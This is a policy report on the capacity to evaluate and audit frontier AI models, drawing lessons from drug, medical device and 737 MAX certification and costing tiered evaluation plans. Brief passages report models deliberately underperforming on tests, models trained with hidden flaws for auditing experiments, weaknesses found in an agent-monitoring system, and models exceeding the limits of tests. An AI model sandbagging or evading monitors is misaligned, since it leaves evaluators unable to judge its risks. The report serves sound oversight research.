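The FDA's fees do not seem to have kept new companies out of the drug market. The fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, which is small compared with the cost of the trials, and a small company can usually get it waived for its first application. Small companies develop many of the new drugs that the FDA approves, although they often sell them to larger companies. The long trials that the FDA's approval standard requires are a bigger obstacle for a new company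 than the wait for FDA review.

A company can usually sell a moderate-risk medical device, by contrast, without new clinical trials if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide these cases within 90 days of its own review time, compared with 180 for a high-risk device that needs full approval. The easier route makes a small change to an old device more attractive than a new design.

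Approving a device because it resembles an earlier one can let a dangerous change through. Each version can be close enough to the one before it, while the latest differs greatly from the last one that anybody tested thoroughly. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which had a metal ball in a metal socket, reached American patients through this kind of approval. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

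### Boeing's employees check for the FAA

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that its design meets safety standards. The FAA lets employees of the manufacturer approve much of the work on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Boeing employees had to put their duty to the FAA before the interests of the company that paid them.

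In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that he estimated the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to stop delegating certification work. The FAA's certification service then had just over 1,300 people, so it would have grown to more than eight times its size.

This estimate is only a rough measure of the shortage. Elwell was defending delegation less than three weeks after the second of two fatal crashes, so he had a reason to make the alternative look expensive. The cost works out to $180,000 per employee, which is plausible for engineers, but the FAA could have taken back the most important approvals without taking back every routine one. Even if the true figure were half as large, the FAA's existing staff could not have kept certifying aircraft at the same rate.

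### What went wrong with the 737 MAX?

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

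Elwell said that FAA staff had spent 110,000 hours on the aircraft over five years. But Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about how the software worked.

The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to MCAS. Boeing had judged that a reaction that slow could be catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

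More reviewers would have helped somewhat. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators recommended that the FAA check whether its Boeing office had enough experienced engineers. But reviewers cannot judge the results of a test they never hear about, and finding a problem does little good if a manager overrules them. METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol had the first limitation, since it depended partly on what OpenAI chose to share.

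When Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, it let the FAA keep delegating routine decisions to manufacturers but gave the agency more control over the riskiest ones. The FAA now approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and can penalise managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review their assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the certification of certain critical design features. The law also authorised money to hire specialists.

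### Why Boeing modified a design from the 1960s

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as an amendment to that certification. The rules for modified aircraft generally apply current standards to the parts that change and allow exceptions for the rest. The FAA has said that its staff spent 200,000 hours on the 787, an all-new aircraft certified in 2011. They spent little more than half as many on the MAX.

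The review rules favoured modifying the 737 over designing a new aircraft, but Boeing and its customers also had good commercial reasons to prefer the older design. Airbus had already announced a more efficient version of its A320, and a new aircraft would have taken Boeing years longer to develop. Airlines also wanted to avoid expensive retraining for their pilots.

This advantage can survive reform. The 2020 law required modern cockpit alerts in any airliner the FAA certified after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, and Congress exempted them, though it required some other safety improvements.

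### How far do these cases apply to AI?

AI developers move much faster than reactor designers. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about eightfold during a review as long as Clinch River's, and more than fourfold during a ten-month drug review. By the end of such a review, the model under review would be well behind the frontier, and its developer might already be using a successor internally.

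The bigger difference is that regulators can keep an unapproved reactor, drug or aircraft off the market. A shortage of reviewers therefore delays the product, which gives companies a reason to pay for more reviewers, as drug manufacturers began to do in 1992. Outside China, an AI developer can usually release a model untested when evaluators are busy, without losing anything. This is why the shortage of AI evaluators has not noticeably limited the number of new models.

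If governments made approval compulsory, new companies might suffer more than established ones. The review fee would probably matter little to a frontier developer, since even a $600,000 audit would add less than 1% to the cost of a $70 million training run. A long wait would matter more, because a start-up with one model would have nothing new to sell in the meantime, while a large company could keep selling its existing products.

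AI evaluators also have less existing evidence and fewer established methods than the NRC, FDA and FAA, which mostly check evidence that the applicant has produced, using methods that specialists have refined for decades. NuScale spent about 11 times as many hours preparing its application as the NRC spends on an average certification. AI evaluators often have to invent the tests and run them, and the results can still be hard to interpret, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluating any new frontier model is therefore more like reviewing NuScale's untested valves than reviewing an ordinary licence amendment.

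All three regulators review modified products more lightly than new ones. Doing the same for AI would be tempting because developers update their models so often, but it would be risky if the lighter review depended on the size of the change, since small changes can be dangerous. The MAX and the hip implant were modifications of familiar products, and someone with an AI model's weights can remove its safeguards for very little money.

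## Can evaluation capacity be expanded instead?

Evaluation capacity can be expanded, and it is already growing. Private evaluators attracted tens of millions of dollars in 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. Simple tests also cost little to repeat on new models. Experienced people and access to the models are now harder to get than money. The quickest way to pay for more auditors is to let developers hire their own, but this gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

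### Private evaluators

METR shows how much one small organisation can add to evaluation capacity. In August 2026 it announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. Between March and early November, METR published ten outside assessments of frontier developers. Only two were pre-deployment evaluations, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the others, it reviewed companies' risk reports, attacked their monitoring systems or investigated how their AI agents behaved. The Opus 5.5 evaluation is notable because Anthropic had reportedly withheld the model from AISI until a US review.

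One team can also cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens.

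Brundage and colleagues propose turning a few such organisations into a profession. Auditors would first earn a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without the basic qualification could still do limited technical work and learn on the job. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers as the largest untapped source of recruits, because many already have the technical skills. Large accounting or consulting firms could run the audits and subcontract the difficult parts to specialists.

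A separate body would then audit the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI body would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the credentials of bad auditors. Governments would approve its standards, but it would be a private non-profit and could pay staff more than a government agency. Setting it up would require legislation, so it is unlikely to help soon.

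Auditors also worry about lawsuits. A developer whose share price falls after a bad report could sue an auditor for far more than the audit fee, and an auditor who fears this may turn down the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith audits, as long as someone remains liable if a model causes harm.

### New laws and the White House accord

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large frontier developers must be audited every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from trusting developers'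 own documents to independent verification.

The number of audits depends on the number of companies, because the auditor checks each company's compliance. If the law covers ten companies and each audit costs $1 million, the low end for the second Assurance Level, the audits will cost $10 million a year. The industry can probably train enough auditors for that by 2028. But an annual compliance audit won't examine each model before release. An auditor could also find that a developer had followed its safety framework without showing that the framework was any good.

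California has concentrated on the supply of auditors, through two laws its governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system, starting in January, in which independent verification organisations with suitable expertise assess AI models, the California State Senate announced. An earlier version of the bill provided for two types of audit, one for compliance with state law and one against an advanced safety standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These laws should make it easier to find competent auditors when the Illinois law creates demand for them.

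The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. But the companies still largely control what outsiders see and which risks they investigate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

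### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The table shows what had followed by mid-November, based on AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's account.

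| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator does | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Faculty, part of Accenture | Evaluates and red-teams models | Anthropic funds the work; it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| Anthropic: METR | Assesses risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
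| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Looks for models that secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI: METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Checks the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
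| OpenAI: Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. METR's staff have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, though they cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. They can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

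OpenAI's arrangements fall short of it. The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the research team members and can choose which employees they talk to. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The assessments are still useful, and no law required OpenAI to agree to them.

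Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Placing six people in each of ten companies would take 60 evaluators, a sizeable share of the few hundred who probably exist.

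Protecting trade secrets could make the shortage worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if it applied only to individuals, nobody could directly compare one company's internal practices with another's.

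### Who pays the auditor?

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can replace one who finds too many problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment also took place in Gujarat, but it was separate from the factory inspection experiment described earlier.

The study covered 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Normally, each plant hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system over two years:

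1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

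Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives, not from hiring better people.

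This is unusually strong evidence that the way auditors are hired affects both what they report and how the companies behave. It does not show which change mattered most, because the first three were introduced together.

Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund, much as drug companies' fees pay for FDA reviewers. A public body would pick the auditor at random from an accredited list, and a second auditor would repeat part of the work. If eight companies each paid $2 million a year, the fund would receive $16 million a year, compared with CAISI's $10 million.

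A similar scheme for AI evaluation would be harder to run than Gujarat's pollution audits. Choosing evaluators at random achieves little if only three or four organisations are qualified. Engineers can quickly repeat a pollution reading with standard instruments, but a second red team might need weeks to repeat an AI evaluation, and could reach a different conclusion even if both teams were honest.

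Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but for now it pays for Accenture's work itself. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies also have a joint business group. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, a condition Accenture seems not to meet.

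Having fewer developers would make auditors less independent. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay under 10%, an auditor needs more than ten clients. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to find that many today. If only three developers remained, each would provide a third of the auditor's income on average, and losing one could ruin the auditor.

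### Fixed tests that repeat cheaply

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The questions are about dual-use procedures, which could make either something useful or something harmful. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has run it on about 30 models. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

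Such tests are cheap to repeat once the questions are written. For a rough calculation with assumed prices, suppose experts spend three hours writing and reviewing each question, at $100 an hour. The 600 questions then cost $180,000. If answering and marking each one takes 10,000 tokens at $20 per million, testing one model costs $120 and testing thirty costs $3,600. For this kind of test, having fewer models would save very little compared with the cost of writing the questions.

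However, a set of questions can't show whether a novice could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. It also doesn't reveal new ways around a model's safeguards, which red teams look for. Scale has to keep the questions away from developers because models can learn the answers to widely shared tests.

Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build more such tests in any field the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in building them, and the first test appeared more than a year and a half after the partnership began in February 2025.

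### Letting AI design and run evaluations

AI could also speed up writing new tests and reading the results. Anthropic's *Bloom* (2025) is a free tool for this. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One AI model invents situations that might trigger the behaviour, the tool runs them on the model under test, and another AI model scores the transcripts. Anthropic says it took only a few days to build evaluations of four behaviours and run them on 16 models.

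Anthropic's staff scored 40 transcripts to check the AI judges. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. The next best judge reached 0.75. The agreement is good, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and a judge could rank transcripts well while scoring all of them too leniently.

AI agents do worse when they have to work out what is wrong with a model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, tested agents on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent found the cause in 13% of attempts, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. In an earlier exercise with a similar model, three of four human teams found the cause, and the fourth had much less access. Agents were better at designing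 a test for a flaw they already knew about, and their tests distinguished a flawed model from a normal one 88% of the time.

Real investigations are messier. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Humans still find faults in automated oversight. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from the non-profit Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses. An AI judge may also share a blind spot with the model it judges, especially if both come from the same developer.

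Even unreliable agents save time if people can check their work quickly. The evaluator in the earlier example had 300 expert-days a year for individual models and spent 15 on each of twenty models. If agents take over ten of those 15 days of work and experts need three days to check the results, each model takes eight expert-days, and the same staff can examine 37 models a year instead of twenty. If checking takes ten days, each model still needs 15 expert-days and the total stays at twenty.

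### Sharing tests between countries

National institutes can save effort by sharing tools, dividing up tests or accepting one another's results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, so they don't have to build their own.

Institutes also test models together. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and worked together on Kimi K3 in 2026. Joint tests let them combine expertise and check each other's findings, but don't increase the number of models examined if both teams run the full test. Two institutes that can each test 13 models a year would cover 26 if they divided the models between them, but only 13 if they both tested the same ones.

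Having institutes accept one another's results would save the most time. When Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the American institute in 2025, its announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, proposed that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already have a similar arrangement for medical device factories. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, they can all rely on one audit by an approved private organisation.

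For this to work in AI, the institutes would have to agree on test methods, since a better scaffold alone can raise a model's score considerably. They would also have to trust each other with the details. The American cyber test is classified, so a foreign institute might have to accept its result without knowing what the test involved. Errors would also spread, as they did when regulators in other countries largely accepted the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, mistakes included. Institutes could reduce this danger by accepting each other's routine results while testing the most capable models themselves.

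Rival developers can also add evaluation capacity. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both have skilled staff and plenty of computing power, but as competitors they are hardly independent.

### What would still be scarce

Many of the people best qualified to audit frontier AI are employees or shareholders of the companies that develop it. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding every shareholder would leave too few auditors. They suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. Government institutes also pay less than companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has still recruited very good people.

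Evaluators need security clearances for tests that involve state secrets, and getting one can take many months. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that already work for the US military, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE. These have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But their staff are already busy with other government projects.

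Computing power is a smaller problem for now. Evaluators can afford ordinary test runs, and developers often supply free tokens. This may change as tests get longer, because an evaluator that needs thousands of dollars of computing power for each task will depend more on the generosity of the company it is testing.

More evaluators do not guarantee more access, because a developer may hesitate to share an unreleased model with ten organisations when it could leak from any of them. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside evaluators. New organisations will need time and money to build good security before they can safely run the most dangerous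 tests.

More staff would also not fix the weaknesses of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about how a model behaves outside the test. Better methods require research, and experienced evaluators have less time for it when they do routine audits.

The quality of evaluation may also fall as the field grows. Suppose experienced evaluators examine 12 of 24 models and find 80% of the serious faults in them. If the faults are spread evenly, they find 40% of the faults in all 24. New firms then examine the other 12 models and find 40% of the faults in those, which raises the overall figure to 60%. But if the experienced evaluators spend so much time training newcomers that their own success rate drops to 50%, the overall figure is only 45%. Customers may still trust all 24 models because someone has tested them.

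Competition for clients could lower standards further, as developers look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want independent groups to publish regular measurements of the amount and quality of auditing. One measure they suggest is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

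## What would a tiered system examine, and what would it miss?

A tiered system would examine about 15 frontier models closely each year, test a few dozen weaker ones briefly, and leave most derivatives to automated screening and sampling. About 100 evaluators could do this, but only if few models need retesting or turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They would still miss models they cannot access and dangers nobody knows how to test for. Most of these gaps would remain even with only three frontier models.

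### How published proposals decide which models get more scrutiny

Several proposals start with a cheap test and test further only when the result gives a reason to. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) bases this approach on the EU law principle of proportionality. A regulator may require a test only if it is informative about a real risk, no equally informative test is less burdensome, and the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

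One example compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and move on to the others if the result was inconclusive, if the model solved nearly everything, or if there were other signs of danger.

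This works only if a model that fails the initial test lacks the ability. AISI found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, and a poor scaffold can also hide an ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes access to a model's internals as especially useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, but outside evaluators have not yet tried this on closed models. The paper reserves such access for the highest of its three levels, which would probably take more than 20 business days. Evaluators would therefore use one of the best checks on the initial test only if they already suspected the model.

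Brundage and colleagues would set the depth of an audit partly by developer. They recommend their basic audit for all frontier AI and a deeper one for the leading companies. They suggest defining a leading company as one that has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Under this definition, a company that fell behind would drop to the basic audit after a year.

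The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines light tests with full assessments. Developers that sign it run automated tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of training, and complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They do much of this work themselves but generally must also involve outside evaluators. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, although models with similar scores can behave differently.

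The drafters stated in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected these rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They also urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) organises testing around the user's stage of life. It proposes automated simulations, expert red-teaming and monitoring after release, with rules for when to escalate. Under such a system, a weak chatbot popular with children might get more scrutiny than a stronger one for programmers.

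### Reviews after an update or an incident

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that reviews on a fixed timetable can be too far apart when AI is changing quickly and can waste effort when little has changed. It suggests updating risk estimates after events such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable model.

Using events to trigger evaluations works only if somebody notices the events. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for how often it evaluates its models. That developer reassesses later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". By the time it notices such an improvement, the model may already be too capable for the existing safeguards.

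The EU code uses both methods. Developers update their risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. They also have to reassess a model after a material change in what it can do or how people use it. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the reassessment before releasing the change.

A serious incident or near miss can also trigger a reassessment, even if it involved a similar model rather than the developer's own. The developer must report its own incidents to the EU's AI Office within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

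Words such as "material" leave developers a lot of discretion. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose more specific triggers:

| What changes | Example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability or refuses far fewer harmful requests | Fully re-evaluate the model |
| Behaviour | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a set limit | Update the documentation |
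| A component | The developer changes a filter, the system prompt or the tools the model can use | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative limits and acknowledge that a developer could tune its model to the fixed prompts while its other behaviour drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or keeping some secret, would make this harder.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse their tasks and scoring methods, and redo only the parts of a review that an update affects. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest examining slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and using automated monitoring for things that change daily.

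### How 100 evaluators might spend a year

Suppose evaluators have 100 evaluator-years to allocate, where an evaluator-year is one person's work for a year. This is roughly what AISI's technical staff could do if they did nothing else. The plan below is illustrative and leaves out the time needed to build the tests.

The last column adjusts the plan to published prices, assuming a cost of $300,000 per evaluator-year. That is more than AISI's top ordinary salary of about $195,000 but less than its overall budget of $400,000 per employee, which also pays for outside research. At $300,000, Brundage and colleagues' basic audit takes one to two evaluator-years, and their second level takes at least 3.3.

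| What evaluators examine | Number | Years each | Total years | Total at published prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, in depth | 15 | 4 | 60 | 50 or more |
| Models behind the frontier | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 50 to 100 |
| Widely used derivatives, by automated screening | Many | Very little | 5 | 5 (no good figure) |
| Randomly sampled derivatives | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 (no good figure) |
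| Reserve for incidents | – | – | 10 | 10 (no good figure) |
| **Total** | | | **100** | **125 or more** |

Fifteen frontier models is in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest. If evaluators instead had to examine all roughly two dozen launches a year estimated earlier, deep examinations alone would take 96 years.

Four evaluator-years per frontier model looks reasonable. That would cost $1.2 million, which is enough for a second-level audit at the low end of the price range. Apollo's work at OpenAI takes two person-years and covers only one kind of risk, but some of what evaluators learn about a company applies to all its models.

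The 0.3 years for each weaker model is too little for even a basic audit. It would cover a team of three or four people for about four weeks, enough for AISI's automated tests and some manual follow-up. Giving all 50 models a basic audit would raise the total to at least 125 years. To stay within 100 years, evaluators could audit 25 of them and only screen the rest.

Screening is cheap because it is mostly automated. At the $120 per model estimated earlier for a 600-question test, screening 1,000 derivatives would cost $120,000, less than half the price of one evaluator-year. Most of the five evaluator-years would go to maintaining the tests and checking suspicious results. Each sampled derivative would get 0.1 evaluator-years, slightly more than two people working for two weeks.

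The reserve is the weakest part of the plan. If each frontier model had two major updates a year, and each retest took a tenth of the original work, retesting would take 12 years of work. That exceeds the ten years in reserve, even without any incidents. If short tests showed that five of the weaker models needed a deep examination, those would take another 18.5 years. Reducing the time for each frontier model from four years to 3.3 would double the reserve to about 20 years, which still would not cover both the retests and the deep examinations.

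### What happens when the workload grows

The next table uses the plan's original unit costs. The lower tiers are the weaker models and the derivatives, which together take 30 years. The reserve stays at ten years.

| Change | Years needed | What evaluators could do with 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Everything in the plan |
| Frontier releases double to 30 | 160 | Fully examine 15 of 30, or spend two years on each |
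| A deep examination takes eight years | 160 | Fully examine 7 of 15 |
| Both | 280 | Fully examine 7 of 30 |
| The lower tiers lose their 30 years | 70 | Spend six years on each of the 15 frontier models |
| Releases double and the lower tiers lose their share | 130 | Fully examine 22 of 30, or spend three years on each |
| Deep examinations take eight years and the lower tiers lose their share | 130 | Fully examine 11 of 15 |

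When frontier work grows, evaluators will be tempted to stop testing the lower tiers, which hold the 50 weaker models and the derivatives, and spend that time on full examinations. This would raise the number of full examinations from 15 to 22 if releases doubled, or from 7 to 11 if each examination took twice as long. However, leading open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber-attack abilities, so some of the 50 untested models might be able to do what alarmed people about frontier models half a year earlier.

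Cutting the lower tiers would also leave evaluators with no way to discover that they had put a model in the wrong tier. They would be especially likely to miss a small model that was unusually good at one dangerous thing. If their workload was too heavy, they would do better to shorten some of the deep examinations, starting with those of models that closely resemble ones they already know.

### What the system would still miss

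If there were only three frontier models, deep examinations would take 12 evaluator-years instead of 60. The 48 evaluator-years saved would help most with changes between reviews and much less with the other gaps.

The plan counts only released models, not those used only inside the developer. The EU code requires a full assessment by the time a model reaches the market, so that deadline never arrives for a model kept inside the company, though the code does call for lighter tests during development. METR has examined internal models at four companies, but only because the companies agreed to it. This gap would remain even with three companies and one public frontier model each, since they could still have dozens of internal versions. But with fewer companies, it would be easier to place evaluators inside all of them.

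**Changes between reviews.** Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their models. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model customers use is the one described in its safety report. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while releasing a series of versions under it. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or could be read that way.

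The problem is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check whether the model has changed. With three frontier models, evaluators could use some of the 48 years to retest each one often. This would narrow the gap considerably, but evaluators could still miss a change that was brief or affected only some users.

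**Models from countries that refuse access.** In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside pre-deployment testing of Chinese systems. Chinese and American restrictions on sharing data and technology make it harder to arrange. Evaluators can test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 once it is public, but that is too late to stop the release. AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 shows that even an ally can be shut out. Having three frontier models would close this gap only if all three developers gave access to evaluators that other countries trusted.

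A tiered system would probably miss a single dangerous derivative. A random sample of 100 from the 620,000 derivatives on Hugging Face has a 1 in 6,200 chance of including any particular one, and screening popular derivatives won't find one that hardly anybody has downloaded. This gap would remain even if all three frontier models had closed weights, because people could still modify weaker open models.

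A tiered system would miss risks for which no test exists. Outside assessments now mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by the model. Evaluators have much less basis for assessing slow social effects, such as people becoming dependent on AI. They also cannot rule out that a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, as METR warned.

*The Watchtower Imperative* suggests a useful way to find missing tests, which is to list combinations of risks and users and count how many have a test, a baseline and a point at which evaluators must investigate further. But the list would leave out any risk nobody has thought of. Having only three frontier models instead of fifteen would free experts to develop new tests, but until they succeeded, evaluators would still miss the same dangers.

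## Would fewer models each be examined more deeply?

Evaluators would probably examine each model more deeply if they kept their budgets and developers released fewer models. Having fewer developers would help much less, because each one can release as many models as it likes. Evaluators could also have less bargaining power with fewer developers. Slower releases would give evaluators more time with each model without reducing the number of developers, but developers would have to agree to them or a law would have to require them.

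### How much time evaluators would gain

The evaluator in the earlier example had 300 expert-days a year for work on individual models. Suppose five companies release four models each, and the evaluator spends 12 days a year on each company, however many models it has, negotiating contracts, getting to know the staff and learning how the company's systems work. That leaves 240 days, or 12 for each of the 20 models.

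| Change | Companies | Releases a year | Expert-days available | Days per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 300 | 12 |
| The companies merge into two but release as much | 2 | 20 | 300 | 14 |
| Three companies close | 2 | 8 | 300 | 35 |
| Three close and the other two release more | 2 | 30 | 300 | 9 |
| Three close and the budget shrinks in line with releases | 2 | 8 | 120 | 12 |
| All five companies release half as often | 5 | 10 | 300 | 24 |

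The mergers add less than two days per model. Closing three companies nearly triples the time for each model, but the gain disappears if the remaining two increase their releases from eight a year to 23. It also disappears if the evaluator's budget shrinks in proportion to the number of releases. American nuclear regulators lost more than half of their licensing staff in a similar way.

The 12 days per company is a guess. At 30 days, the mergers would raise the time per model from 7.5 days to 12, a much larger gain than at 12 days per company. Having fewer companies would therefore help auditors, who study the whole organisation, more than it would help people who test models.

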